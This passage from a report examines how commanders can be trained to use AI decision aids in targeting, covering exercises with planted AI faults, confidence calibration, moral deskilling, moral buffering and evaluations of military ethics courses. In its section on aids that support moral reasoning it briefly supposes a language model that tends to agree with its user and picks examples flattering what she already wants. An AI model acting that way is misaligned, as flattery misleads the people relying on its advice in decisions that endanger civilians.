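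*Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), also by Hawley, describes an attempt to do this. The laboratory and the Army's air defence school built a demonstration course around deliberate practice, or repeated work on difficult tasks with expert instruction. Soldiers from an operational Patriot unit took part, and Hawley reports positive results but gives no scores and mentions no comparison group. Afterwards, units could get the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method. Hawley thinks the method should have taken priority, because decades of military research suggest that course design often matters more than simulator realism.

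*Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop trainer that a later project produced for less experienced crew members. The Army also added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that the courses had not become much longer, and that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

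Even a good course would not have solved the problem of rotation. Hawley cites research that people need several years of full-time work on a system as complex as Patriot to become solidly competent, and the Army kept moving soldiers to other jobs before then. Commanders rotate too. An American brigade commander usually holds the post for about two years. If it takes a year to learn how the brigade's AI aid behaves, she will be new to it for half her command, and after an update she might have to learn it again. Staff officers who stay longer could preserve some of this knowledge, if the commander knows to ask them.

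Hawley had warned about these dangers in a 1992 paper, so the later analysis is not just hindsight. But Hawley was a participant who had long argued for more training, and the account is stronger evidence that the old training was inadequate than of how well a better course would work.

### Exercises and field experiments

In 2019 Brigadier General David Kumashiro told a conference that one wargame a year was not enough, Breaking Defense reported. He was helping to run Air Force command experiments every four months, and he also wanted junior leaders to practise making decisions without the network. Several American programmes now offer regular experience with AI.

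Since 2020, the XVIII Airborne Corps has used the Scarlet Dragon exercises to learn about Maven. A training range meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for intuitive expertise unusually well. The organisers know where they put each target, so they can tell an analyst the same day whether a mark was right. Repeating the exercise also lets soldiers see how the software changes. The corps's "1,000 Decisions an hour" exercise could give even better feedback, because the trainers inject the detections and could score every answer. But a range has no real enemy and few civilians whose workshops and lorries look like military ones. The base rate of real targets may therefore be lower in a city than on the range where officers learned to judge Maven.

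In the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments, battle managers and software teams receive the same tactical problems and produce courses of action. Major General Robert Claude said in September 2025 that an AI had produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people had taken about 16 minutes to produce three, but that the AI's plans were not all viable. After the third experiment, the Air Force reported that 97% of the best software's solutions were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human ones.

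The improvement is impressive, though the comparison is between the best software and people in general. How the participants learned which plans were bad matters more for a commander's education. Experts can usefully point out that a plan sends a tanker aircraft within range of enemy missiles, but they cannot say how an enemy would have responded to a plan that nobody carried out. An officer could therefore leave such an experiment better at recognising plans that experts dislike, without knowing whether she can recognise plans that would fail.

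Most exercises also leave out exhaustion. In an article for the Modern War Institute, the Army research psychologist Michael Hay proposes testing leaders with AI at the Army's combat training centres, where whole units fight mock battles for days. Researchers would vary fatigue, stress and tempo, and compare ways of presenting the AI's advice, such as confidence scores, ranked lists and colour codes. Hay notes that the Army sets temperature limits for its tanks and suggests finding comparable operating limits for its leaders. A unit might discover that its officers accept wrong advice much more often after a second night without sleep.

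The proposal fills a gap, but it would need a lot of data. If rested officers followed 10% of wrong recommendations and exhausted ones followed 20%, researchers would need about 200 wrong recommendations in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if the same few officers responded to all of them. Brigade commanders could not make that many decisions in one rotation, but analysts could, and researchers could combine results from several rotations.

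### An exercise with planted faults

A headquarters can run a simpler exercise in a day or two. The trainers take 100 AI recommendations from an earlier exercise, for which they know the correct answers, and arrange for 20 to be wrong. Some of the wrong ones mark farm machinery as a gun. Others rely on an outdated database entry, or forecast an attack from a report that describes last year's manoeuvres. The trainers also delete the marks from a few real vehicles, to see whether anyone still notices the vehicles.

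For each AI recommendation, the commander sees what her staff would normally show her. She accepts or rejects the recommendation and says how confident she is that her decision is right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. A trainer writes down the number before revealing the answer, because people who know the answer tend to remember having been surer of it than they were.

Suppose the commander says "90%" for 50 of her decisions, and 35 of them turn out to be right. She was right 70% of the time, so she is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Bad luck is very unlikely to explain the gap, because a commander who was really right 90% of the time would do this badly less than once in 10,000 such exercises. Seven right out of ten would be much weaker evidence of overconfidence, because such a commander would do that badly or worse about 7% of the time.

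The trainers then look at where the errors were.

| Decisions made with 90% confidence | Number | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in the open | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Vehicles under trees | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Buildings from the database | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Forecasts of enemy movements | 8 | 4 | 50% |

This commander judges vehicles in the open well, so telling her to be less confident in general would only slow her down there. Her confidence in decisions about buildings is no more reliable than a coin toss. The numbers in each row are small, so the trainers should test her on another 30 buildings the next day before drawing a firm conclusion. If the result holds, she could require a second source for every building and continue to trust her judgement of vehicles.

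In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) studied 28 people, half of them experienced military pilots. In an F-16 simulator, participants directed uncrewed aircraft searching for air defences. A tablet gave each possible target a score, which was sometimes misleading, and participants could check it against the individual sensor readings. After each decision they received a report on whether they had been right, and they rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout the mission. Trainers could borrow most of this design, but they should ask for confidence in each decision rather than trust in the system. They could then compare a stated confidence, such as 90%, with the results, which they can't do with a trust rating of 4.

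The aid's confidence scores may influence how people learn to state their own confidence. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) compared 300 people who saw an AI's overly cautious probabilities, the same AI's corrected probabilities, or its answers without probabilities. The overly cautious probabilities improved people's own calibration, perhaps because the AI's caution offset their overconfidence. Trainers should therefore also test the commander without the aid's scores, in case she has only learned to copy them.

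### Whether trainees learn to expect faults

Soldiers quickly work out what an exercise is about. If one in five of the AI's recommendations is wrong, they may start rejecting any that look slightly odd, and keep doing so in operations where the AI is much more accurate. They would then trust it too little instead of too much.

Suppose a commander follows 80% of wrong AI recommendations and rejects 5% of right ones before training. After training, she follows 30% of the wrong ones but rejects 30% of the right ones. Each wrong recommendation she follows counts as four units of harm, and each right one she rejects counts as one.

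| | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise (20 wrong, 80 right), before training | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| Exercise (20 wrong, 80 right), after training | 6 | 24 | 48 |
| Operation (20 wrong, 380 right), before training | 16 | 19 | 83 |
| Operation (20 wrong, 380 right), after training | 6 | 114 | 138 |

The training appears to work in the exercise, but it makes the commander's decisions worse in an operation where only 5% of the AI's recommendations are wrong. She would do better after the training, however, if following wrong advice were 19 times as bad as rejecting right advice. Some extra suspicion is therefore justified for strikes, but probably not for ammunition deliveries.

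Bahner and colleagues did not measure how often their students rejected correct diagnoses, so their experiment does not show how large this effect is. The students who had experienced misses did check the system more often when nothing was wrong, making about 19 mouse clicks a minute compared with 14. That is a modest amount of extra work in a simulation, but a busy staff would notice it.

Making planted faults as rare as real ones would remove the distortion, but it would also remove most of the practice. At a fault rate of one in 1,000, a day's exercise would probably contain none. Rare faults are also easier to miss. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of the objects they were looking for when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

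It seems best to teach officers what errors look like separately from how often they occur. A first session with many faults can teach the former. Later sessions should have a realistic fault rate, with no planted faults in some of them, and trainers should score rejecting good advice as strictly as accepting bad advice. They should also tell officers the error rate measured in real use, so that officers don't have to infer it from the exercise. Between exercises, test cases in the ordinary review queue would give officers a reason to keep checking for errors.

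When trainers plant errors in an exercise, officers may also learn to spot the trainers' style instead of the aid's errors. Real mistakes from the unit's own logs are harder to recognise as plants than invented ones. For failures that have not happened yet, trainers could adapt Klein's "premortem", which Kahneman and Klein recommend. The trainers ask the staff to imagine that the aid has led the brigade into a disaster, and give everyone two minutes to write down how it happened. The answers can supply faults for the next exercise, including some that the trainers would not have thought of.

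## Ethical competence, and whether AI weakens it

Practice with planted faults can teach a commander to recognize when an AI recommendation is probably wrong, but it teaches her little about what to do when the AI has found a real target and the strike would still be a mistake. That decision takes ethical competence, which psychologists and military teachers divide into parts. An AI decision aid can strengthen one part while weakening another.

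### The parts of ethical competence

The American psychologist James Rest proposed in the 1980s that moral behaviour has four components. A person must notice that a situation raises a moral question, judge what would be right, want to do it more than she wants other things, and carry it through despite obstacles. Four officers could approve the same bad strike and each need a different kind of help, because one saw nothing wrong, one reasoned badly, one cared more about promotion and one lost her nerve in front of a general.

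Military ethics training in the Netherlands uses a longer list. Bosch and Wortel (2009), in *Versterking van de morele competentie*, adopt a definition of moral competence as the ability and willingness to carry out tasks adequately and carefully, taking account of all the interests at stake, on the basis of a reasonable assessment of the facts. They divide it into six elements: a morally competent officer knows her own values, sees which values a situation threatens, reaches a judgement, can discuss it with others, is willing and able to act on it, and is willing and able to answer for it to herself and others. They put self-knowledge first because people who don't know what they value often miss the moral side of a situation.

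The largest difference from Rest's list is the ability to explain and answer for a decision. An officer could satisfy all four of Rest's components and do the right thing without being able to say why. That is not enough for a commander, because her staff have to carry out the decision and other people may die as a result. If she can only say that the system ranked the target first, she has said where the recommendation came from but given no reason for accepting it.

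### One recommendation, from the screen to the inquiry

Suppose an aid recommends striking a warehouse where the enemy stores rockets. The intelligence is correct, but a school opened across the street last year.

An aid that compares its targets with public maps could mark the school, which a tired analyst might miss. But if the designers hid civilian buildings to keep the screen clear, the school will not appear and the commander will have no reason to ask about it. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) calls this the "triage trap" and distinguishes it from automation bias, in which the commander sees the information but gives it the wrong weight. A commander who has learned to doubt the machine's recommendations could check carefully that the warehouse holds rockets and still never think of the school, so she also needs to ask what the display leaves out.

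Once she knows about the school, the aid can help her judge by estimating the blast damage from different bombs and showing that the school is empty at night. But it can also make the judgement look finished when it isn't. An estimate of no deaths from a night strike leaves out that 200 children may have no school the next morning, because somebody decided to count only casualties.

Software has less influence on whether the commander wants to do right, though it has some. A photograph of the playground may affect her more than a number would. A running total of targets struck gives her a reason to hurry.

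Suppose she decides to wait until night. The aid can send her order to every unit within seconds and plan the later strike. But if approving the strike now takes one click, while postponing it takes a written explanation and a call to higher headquarters, she may approve it even though she has judged well.

After a decision, a log of what the commander saw and who objected would help her answer for it. A language model could also write a justification for her, but if she had none of its reasons in mind when she decided, even a good justification would make her look accountable without showing how she made the decision.

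### Practical wisdom

The commander needs what Aristotle called *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability gained by practice to judge rightly what to do in a particular situation. *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (Ringquist and Thompson, 2026), by two teachers at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, contrasts it with technical skill, which follows fixed rules, and with the philosopher's knowledge of universal truths. A gunner can calculate a shell's path by rule, but a commander has no rule for deciding whether to wait for night when the enemy might move the rockets at dusk.

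Defenders of the idea that practical wisdom comes only from practice give two reasons. First, the details that matter vary too much to list in advance. Bosch and Wortel explain that many virtues lie between two vices, as generosity lies between stinginess and waste, but the right point is not simply the midpoint and differs from case to case. They conclude that no checklist can guarantee a good soldier. Second, people form their character by what they repeatedly do. As Aristotle puts it in the translation that Ringquist and Thompson quote, "we become just by doing just acts". He also observed that young people can be excellent at mathematics but are not thought to have practical wisdom, because they lack experience of particular cases.

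These reasons show that practice is necessary, but not that it is enough. An officer who approves doubtful strikes for a year is also practising, and may become quicker and more comfortable at approving them. She lacks the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein require, because an assessment after a strike shows whether the target was destroyed, not whether it was right to hit it. Moral feedback has to come from people, such as a lawyer who objects, a colleague who would have waited, or families who live near the target.

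### The moral deskilling argument

Green's *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling* defines moral deskilling as the loss of skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice, and credits the idea to a 2015 paper by the philosopher Shannon Vallor. That paper's title also mentions moral "upskilling", so Vallor did not present the loss as inevitable. Vallor had already applied the idea to armed forces in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), arguing that the risk remains significant even when a person stays "on the loop", supervising a machine and able to step in. Ringquist and Thompson extend the argument to decision aids. They accept that an aid may make decisions more accurate and less biased, but argue that it can still erode the judgement of commanders and staffs who habitually defer to it.

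The argument has four premises:

1. Moral judgement is a skill.
2. People lose skills that they do not practise.
3. AI decision aids take away the practice.
4. Commanders will still need the skill.

If all four are true, armed forces that adopt these aids will have commanders who judge worse when it matters.

The first premise fits some parts of ethical competence better than others. Officers can get better at noticing and weighing what is at stake, much as a doctor gets better at reading X-rays. Wanting to do right is different. Aristotle pointed out that a craftsman who makes a mistake on purpose is better at the craft than one who makes it by accident, whereas someone who does wrong on purpose is morally worse. *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017), a later chapter by Vallor, likewise treats wisdom as more than expertise, because it also requires a habit of responsible self-regulation.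 An officer who lacks practice might therefore be slower to notice the school but care just as much about the children.

### Endoscopists who worked with AI

The best-known evidence for the second premise comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI polyp-detection aid in late 2021. The clinics used the aid on some days and not on others. The researchers looked only at examinations done without it, and compared those from the roughly three months before its introduction with those from the roughly three months after.

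The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Inexperience can't explain it, because the 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

Other changes might explain the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI to 1,382 afterwards, so the doctors may have been busier or seen different patients. One result supports this explanation. When the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. If they had lost only their unaided skill, the AI should have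 kept the rate at least as high as before. The number of advanced adenomas per examination also hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advised caution about concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. Budzyń and colleagues were also cautious, calling their study "hypothesis-generating" in a published reply to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other critics.

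The effect did not appear in a larger Norwegian trial. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
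| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly from the first phase to the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. But they did not count smaller polyps, so they could have missed a decline in finding those. In a third study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though the study covered only six doctors.

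People do lose some skills when they stop using them, but these studies do not establish that working with an AI aid causes a lasting loss. Even if they did, the result would apply to only part of ethical competence. Of the military tasks, searching an image for signs of a school is the most like searching a bowel wall for polyps. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when an AI was marking polyps, and an analyst who waits for the software's boxes may well do the same. Deciding whether the rockets justify the danger to the school is a different activity. A laboratory test can show whether a growth that a doctor removed was an adenoma, but a commander has no such test of whether her decision was just.

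To test moral judgement directly, researchers could give officers a set of difficult cases without AI, assign half to use an aid for a year, and then give everyone new cases without it. Independent judges who did not know which officers had used the aid would assess what each officer noticed and how well she explained her reasons. The judges would sometimes disagree about the right decision, but they could agree more easily on whether an officer had noticed, for example, a school near the target.

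### Whether aids take away the practice

Whether the third premise holds depends on what the aid does and what the staff do with the time it saves. An aid that finds trucks in a photograph takes over very little moral practice, but one that turns the photograph, the law and the commander's priorities into a recommendation can take over much more. Defence Connect's *From aye, aye to AI* makes this point about language models and doctrine, the official guidance on how to fight. Working out what doctrine means for a particular case forces an officer to reconstruct the circumstances and makes the judgement her own. If a model gives her a yes or no, she can approve the decision without having to understand it.

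People can also ignore an aid, as the trainee officers in the Australian experiment did with its labels, and then they lose no practice. Ringquist and Thompson are more worried about repeated deference, which they connect with *akrasia*, Aristotle's term for weakness of will. The comparison fits only some cases. On the usual reading, a weak-willed person acts against her better judgement, like an officer who knows she should look at the image but accepts the aid's mark because she is tired. An officer who believes the aid judges better than she does may be mistaken, but she isn't weak-willed. Showing her the aid's errors might help, but telling her to be more disciplined will not.

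The harm is likely to be greatest among junior officers. Today's generals learned to judge before these aids existed, just as the Polish doctors had learned to find polyps without help. A lieutenant who has always started from an AI recommendation may never acquire that skill. If so, the damage would become visible only when her generation takes command, perhaps 20 years from now, and tests of current commanders would not detect it.

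### Whether commanders will still need the skill

Moral judgement is harder to give up than the skills people have handed over to calculators and autopilots without regret, the comparison van de Sande and colleagues make for AI in medicine. Ringquist and Thompson point out that commanders will sometimes have no access to AI, and Dobos and colleagues add that officers will meet dilemmas for which an aid offers no guidance or bad guidance. A commander also needs moral judgement while the aid is working, because she cannot know whether it is safe to leave a moral question to a machine unless she can recognise a bad answer.

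The fourth premise is therefore the strongest, but it doesn't follow that commanders should avoid AI. Suppose a staff without an aid makes 10 wrongful strikes in every 100. With the aid it makes only 5, but its judgement weakens, so that it makes 20 in every 100 when the aid is unavailable. If the aid is unavailable for one strike in 20, the average is

0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 20 = 5.75.

The staff still makes far fewer mistakes than before. The aid would have to be unavailable for a third of all strikes before the loss of skill cancelled the benefit.

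The calculation is too favourable to the aid in two respects. A staff with weaker judgement will also catch fewer of the aid's mistakes, so the 5 may rise over time. And the aid is most likely to fail in unfamiliar situations or under enemy jamming, when one decision might affect a whole town. Still, an argument about the commander's character has to be weighed against the number of strikes that go wrong, because those strikes endanger the people living near the targets.

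### Intuition in command

*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) makes a related argument about intuition. The Prussian general and theorist Carl von Clausewitz used *coup d'œil* to mean a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what matters most in it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that officers develop this ability through education, experience and repeated independent judgement, and that AI undermines it in three ways: commanders get used to deferring, headquarters that use similar models lose the variety of views that helps people recognise surprise and deception, and political and ethical choices become part of the system's design, where commanders cannot see them.

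The third point adds the most to the deskilling argument. In the warehouse example, somebody decided to leave schools off the display and to count only casualties in the estimate. Even a commander with excellent judgement cannot apply it to a choice that a contractor made two years earlier and nobody told her about.

The evidence for the first point is less convincing. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research finding that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time, even when the recommendations are demonstrably wrong. Most students in the spacecraft experiment followed a wrong diagnosis, but the West Point cadets seldom followed wrong advice. The rate varies too much with the task and the person for a single range to describe all commanders.

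Historians tend to credit generals with *coup d'œil* after they have won, but not generals who saw the decisive point just as vividly and were wrong. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, some of the intuition that AI might displace was never reliable. The commander still needs to form her own view, though, because otherwise she has nothing to compare the machine's answer with.

### Three replies to the deskilling argument

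One reply is that AI aids free people to think about moral questions. Van de Sande and colleagues describe a similar effect in medicine, which they call "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to other parts. This is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills doctors need when the tool fails or misleads them, so they recommend scheduled work with the AI switched off. Military staffs could save a lot of time, because gathering data used to take up most of it. But commanders can use that time to think about moral questions only if it isn't filled with more targets, and so far armed forces have used much of it to strike more targets.

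Another reply is that war has never taught judgement well. Commanders have always made decisions while frightened, exhausted or grieving, and many learned bad habits. This is a good reason to doubt that commanders were wise before AI, but it does not show that less practice would make them better. Rebera and Wood (2025) argue that the virtues of a good soldier still play a crucial part in ethical decisions, and cite the conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine. If they are right, technology and distance do not destroy moral judgement by themselves. But this evidence may not apply to commanders, because a drone pilot usually watches the person she may kill, while a commander may see only a mark on a map.

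A third reply comes from Ringquist and Thompson themselves, who concede that people who routinely ignore tools that could improve their decisions may lack prudence. "Prudence" is the traditional translation of *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, so a commander who refused a better tool in order to keep her practical wisdom would show that she lacked it. She can maintain her judgement and still benefit from the tool by practising without it in training, where a worse decision hurts nobody, and using it in operations when it has proved reliable.

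### Moral buffering

A commander may notice the school, judge well and still feel that the decision is not really hers. Moral buffering means using a machine's advice, often unconsciously, to reduce one's own sense of responsibility. Dobos and colleagues take the term from a 2006 article by Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, and describe moral buffering as emotional insulation. If the strike goes wrong, the commander can share the blame with the system or with the people who authorised its use, so she has less reason to take care beforehand.

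Buffering differs from deskilling in its timing and its remedy. Deskilling would take months or years and last for some time after the aid was gone, whereas buffering could affect a highly skilled officer on her first day with an aid and stop when the aid was switched off. More practice at moral reasoning would do little to prevent buffering, but requiring her to sign for the decision and give her own reasons might help, as accountability helped the students on the simulated flight task.

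The evidence for buffering is suggestive but indirect. In experiments that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in 2025, people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Fewer than one in five were honest when they could delegate the report to a machine by choosing a setting between accuracy and profit, which let them cheat without telling the machine to lie. A commander who tells an AI aid to maximise military effect is in a similar position, but one who approves each target by name can less easily ignore what she is doing.

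In an earlier experiment by Emilie Caspar and colleagues (2016), volunteers gave someone a painful shock, either on another person's orders or by their own choice. They perceived a longer delay between pressing the key and its result when they had been ordered to do it, which psychologists interpret as a sign of a weaker sense of having caused the result. An AI aid only recommends, so its effect could be smaller, unless officers come to treat its recommendations as orders.

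An Israeli intelligence officer told reporters in 2024 that Lavender "did it coldly", and that this made it easier. That sounds like buffering, but the officer also trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Some emotional distance may protect civilians from an angry commander, though too much may mean that nobody feels responsible for them.

### Aids that support moral reasoning

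Designers could also build aids that give commanders practice in using their own judgement. *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* (Johnson, 2026) argues for systems that support moral reasoning without replacing it. Its approach combines attention to character with firm moral limits and a concern for consequences. The proposals include mandatory ways to override the system, training for particular settings, and a military version of "ethical exemplarism", the idea that people learn to act well by imitating those they admire.

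In the warehouse case, such an aid might show the commander the school before the rockets, ask what would make her wait, describe how a respected officer handled a similar case, and only then give its recommendation. This would give her practice at noticing and judging, and her answers would later help her explain the decision. The officer used as an example would need to be chosen carefully, because someone admired in one army may be notorious among the people that army bombed. A language model that tends to agree with its user might also pick an example that supports what she already wanted to do.

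Good advice does not automatically improve the person who receives it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked on difficult diagnoses. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant, although the model alone scored 92%. A commander might also gain little from an AI aid that asks her moral questions, because she could click through them without thinking, especially if she had to answer the same ones 50 times a day. The questions would suit the warehouse decision, where she has until nightfall, much better than a decision about a missile that will land in a minute.

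## Teaching ethical decision-making for operations with AI

Armed forces taught ethics long before they had AI decision aids. They teach rules and law, discuss theories and cases, try to build character, and run scenarios in field training. These methods mostly assume that an officer sees the situation herself or hears about it from another person, so each is incomplete when part of the advice comes from a machine.

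### Four ways of teaching ethics

Rules and law take the least time to teach. A lawyer or a unit leader explains, often with slides, whom soldiers may attack, how to treat prisoners and which orders to refuse. In a 2001 survey of 188 officers at the US Army's staff college, 82% had learned the law of war from slides, but only 28% found them effective. Discussions and seminars were rated effective by 78%. AI adds a harder problem, because an officer applies the rule against attacking civilians only if she suspects that civilians may be there. If an AI aid has labelled a house as a command post, she may know the rule and still see no reason to think of it.

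Theories and cases give commanders practice in reasoning. West Point's core philosophy course covers critical thinking, ethical theory and the ethics of war, and about 1,200 cadets take it each year, according to PhilPeople's *Chris Mayer*, a profile of its director. Ethics classes often use the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless the student diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Ringquist and Thompson change the problem so that the student designs the AI model that chooses the track, and argue that the student is still responsible for who dies. Their version is better for teaching responsibility, but the student still knows how many people are on each track, while a commander with an AI aid also has to ask whether the five people are really there.

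American officer training uses a historical case called *Ordinary Soldiers*, about a German battalion commander in Belarus in 1941 who ordered three company commanders to kill all the Jews in their areas. One obeyed at once and one refused. The third hesitated until the order came in writing, then told his first sergeant to have it carried out and busied himself with paperwork. He is relevant to a class on AI because he distanced himself from a decision that was still his. However, the order was plainly criminal, so the case doesn't teach officers to recognize a wrong AI recommendation, which usually looks reasonable.

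Character training aims to make good conduct a habit. *Ethical education* (2019), an article on the German armed forces, divides ethical competence into knowing, internalising and practising good norms. It stresses internalising because people who have to think hard about their values every time will sometimes break a norm without noticing. German officers also learn the Koblenz Decision Check, which tests decisions against the "fire of public opinion". A commander could ask whether the public would accept "the system ranked it first" as a reason for a strike. In Australia, the military's centre for leadership and ethics is developing character-based leadership training for each career stage, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Neither programme is specific to AI, but repeated training suits software that changes every few months.

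Character training also depends on role models. The US Army's manual on developing leaders advises soldiers who want to get better at telling right from wrong to watch and copy someone who does it well. Few senior officers have used AI aids for long, so a lieutenant may have no experienced officer to learn from and may instead copy whoever approves targets fastest.

Field training adds the stress that classrooms lack. Messervey, Peach and colleagues (2022), in *Training for Heat-of-the-Moment Thinking*, point out that ethics training has concentrated on careful deliberation, while extreme conditions can lead people to think quite differently. In a Norwegian experiment published in 2001, for example, 44 cadets who had gone five days without sleep were ordered to attack a camp with what looked like realistic dummies as targets. The targets were living people, who began to move around before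 the order to fire, but 26 cadets still tried to shoot. The trainers had secretly disabled their weapons. Of the 18 who held fire, 16 had noticed that the people were alive, but only one tried to warn the others. An analyst who doubts an AI's mark but says nothing fails in the same way as the cadets who held fire without warning the others.

In *Battlefield ethics training*, Thompson and Jetly (2014) want hard field exercises to include ethical scenarios. They cite a survey in which about 80% of American soldiers and marines had received training on the treatment of civilians, yet about a quarter had faced ethical situations in Iraq where they were unsure how to respond.

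Such scenarios usually put trainees face to face with the people at risk, while a commander looking at a screen is removed from them. This difference may matter. *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* (Thompson, Granek and Vartanian, 2026) describes a Canadian field experiment in which trainee UN observers felt more committed to saving lives when the victims were closer. An exercise for commanders could show them only a map and the aid's recommendation while role players occupy the real site. The commanders would then meet the role players at the debriefing.

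### Ethics training during the war in Iraq

The best-known evaluation of military ethics training took place in Iraq. In a 2007 survey, 14% of American soldiers there said they had unnecessarily damaged or destroyed private property, and only 34% said they would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant. An American division commander then ordered ethics training for every soldier under his command.

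The division's psychiatrist led the team that wrote the course, which lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Soldiers watched short film clips, such as a village search in *Platoon*, and discussed them in small groups. Senior leaders taught the leaders below them, who then taught their own subordinates, all using a script with questions. Leaders could link the discussion to problems in their unit.

In *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) compared two random samples from one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. They surveyed the first sample about four months before the training and the second three to four months after it.

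| What soldiers reported | Before (397 soldiers) | After (421 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Met ethical situations where they didn't know how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |

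All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for hitting and kicking. They are large for a course of at most 90 minutes, but the whole brigade took it, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Thompson and Jetly write that the second survey compared soldiers with their own earlier answers, but the surveys were anonymous and the two samples were separate, so nobody could follow an individual soldier.

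Soldiers' own reports are a weak measure of their conduct, especially after leaders have told them what conduct is expected. This is a bigger problem for the question about whether they would report a comrade than for the questions about what they had done, because it is easy to give the expected answer about reporting.

The fighting may also have changed. Warner and colleagues found that combat exposure was the strongest predictor of misconduct. In the first survey, three to four months into the deployment, 50% of soldiers had been attacked or ambushed. In the second, about seven months later, 51% had. The wording of the question suggests that soldiers counted from the start of the deployment. If so, very few came under attack for the first time in those seven months, and a quieter period could explain some of the improvement. But more soldiers in the second sample had fired their weapons,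 and across Iraq, soldiers who had been there longer tended to behave worse. The course probably did some good, though the size of its effect is unknown.

It also dealt with conduct that soldiers could recognise as wrong, such as looting. A commander who approves a bad AI recommendation usually thinks she is doing the right thing, so similar training might affect her less. The format is easier to transfer. A brigade commander could spend an hour with her staff, using examples from their own logs to explain what she wants them to do when a recommendation looks wrong.

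### The Swiss course and the limits of test scores

A 2011 Swiss study by Seiler and colleagues measured reasoning. At the Swiss Military Academy in Zurich, 46 officers took a five-day course of six hours a day. For each of six dilemmas, the officers answered a fixed set of questions alone, discussed their answers in small groups, agreed on the best solution and presented it to the others. A comparison group of 86 captains and majors came from other courses.

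Before and after the course, the officers wrote short essays on two dilemmas, and independent raters scored the essays. The trained officers became better at recognising what was at stake, developing alternatives and justifying their decisions. Six months later, 20 of the 46 took the test again. They still scored higher than before the course, though lower than on its last day.

The researchers did not assign officers to the groups at random, and more than half of the trained officers did not take the later test. The scoring also rewarded the method that the course had taught. An officer who had learned to list alternatives and give reasons would score higher even if she made the same choice as before. That skill still has some value for a commander who must explain her decisions, but the essays don't show how she would act when she is tired and a superior is waiting for her decision.

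Other studies had mixed results. Agarwal, Williams and Miller (2020) found that a semester at the US National Defense University did not change how students reasoned about moral problems. Siedlik and colleagues followed 55 new US Marines in a martial arts programme that includes discussions of ethics. Over six weeks the marines became more willing to act unethically and to approve of it in others, though other parts of their training could have caused this. *Advancing ethics support in military organizations* calls a tool for reflecting on values promising, based partly on evaluation notes from 755 participants, but people can find a course valuable without making better decisions afterwards.

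Trainees can give better answers yet behave worse, even within one exercise. In another of the Canadian experiments, trainee observers faced a militia leader who was either calm or angry. With the angry leader, they tried harder to calm the situation and reported more empathy. But researchers who watched the recordings rated the trainees' behaviour as condescending, insulting or threatening more often than with the calm leader. Judged by a questionnaire alone, the trainees would have seemed to handle the angry leader better.

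In *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war*, Bell (2024) tried to connect attitudes with conduct. Bell surveyed 1,126 American officer trainees at the start or end of their training. West Point cadets near graduation were more willing than new cadets to risk their own unit's safety to limit civilian deaths. Shorter and part-time programmes made little difference to that willingness, but they did make trainees give civilians more weight relative to military advantage.

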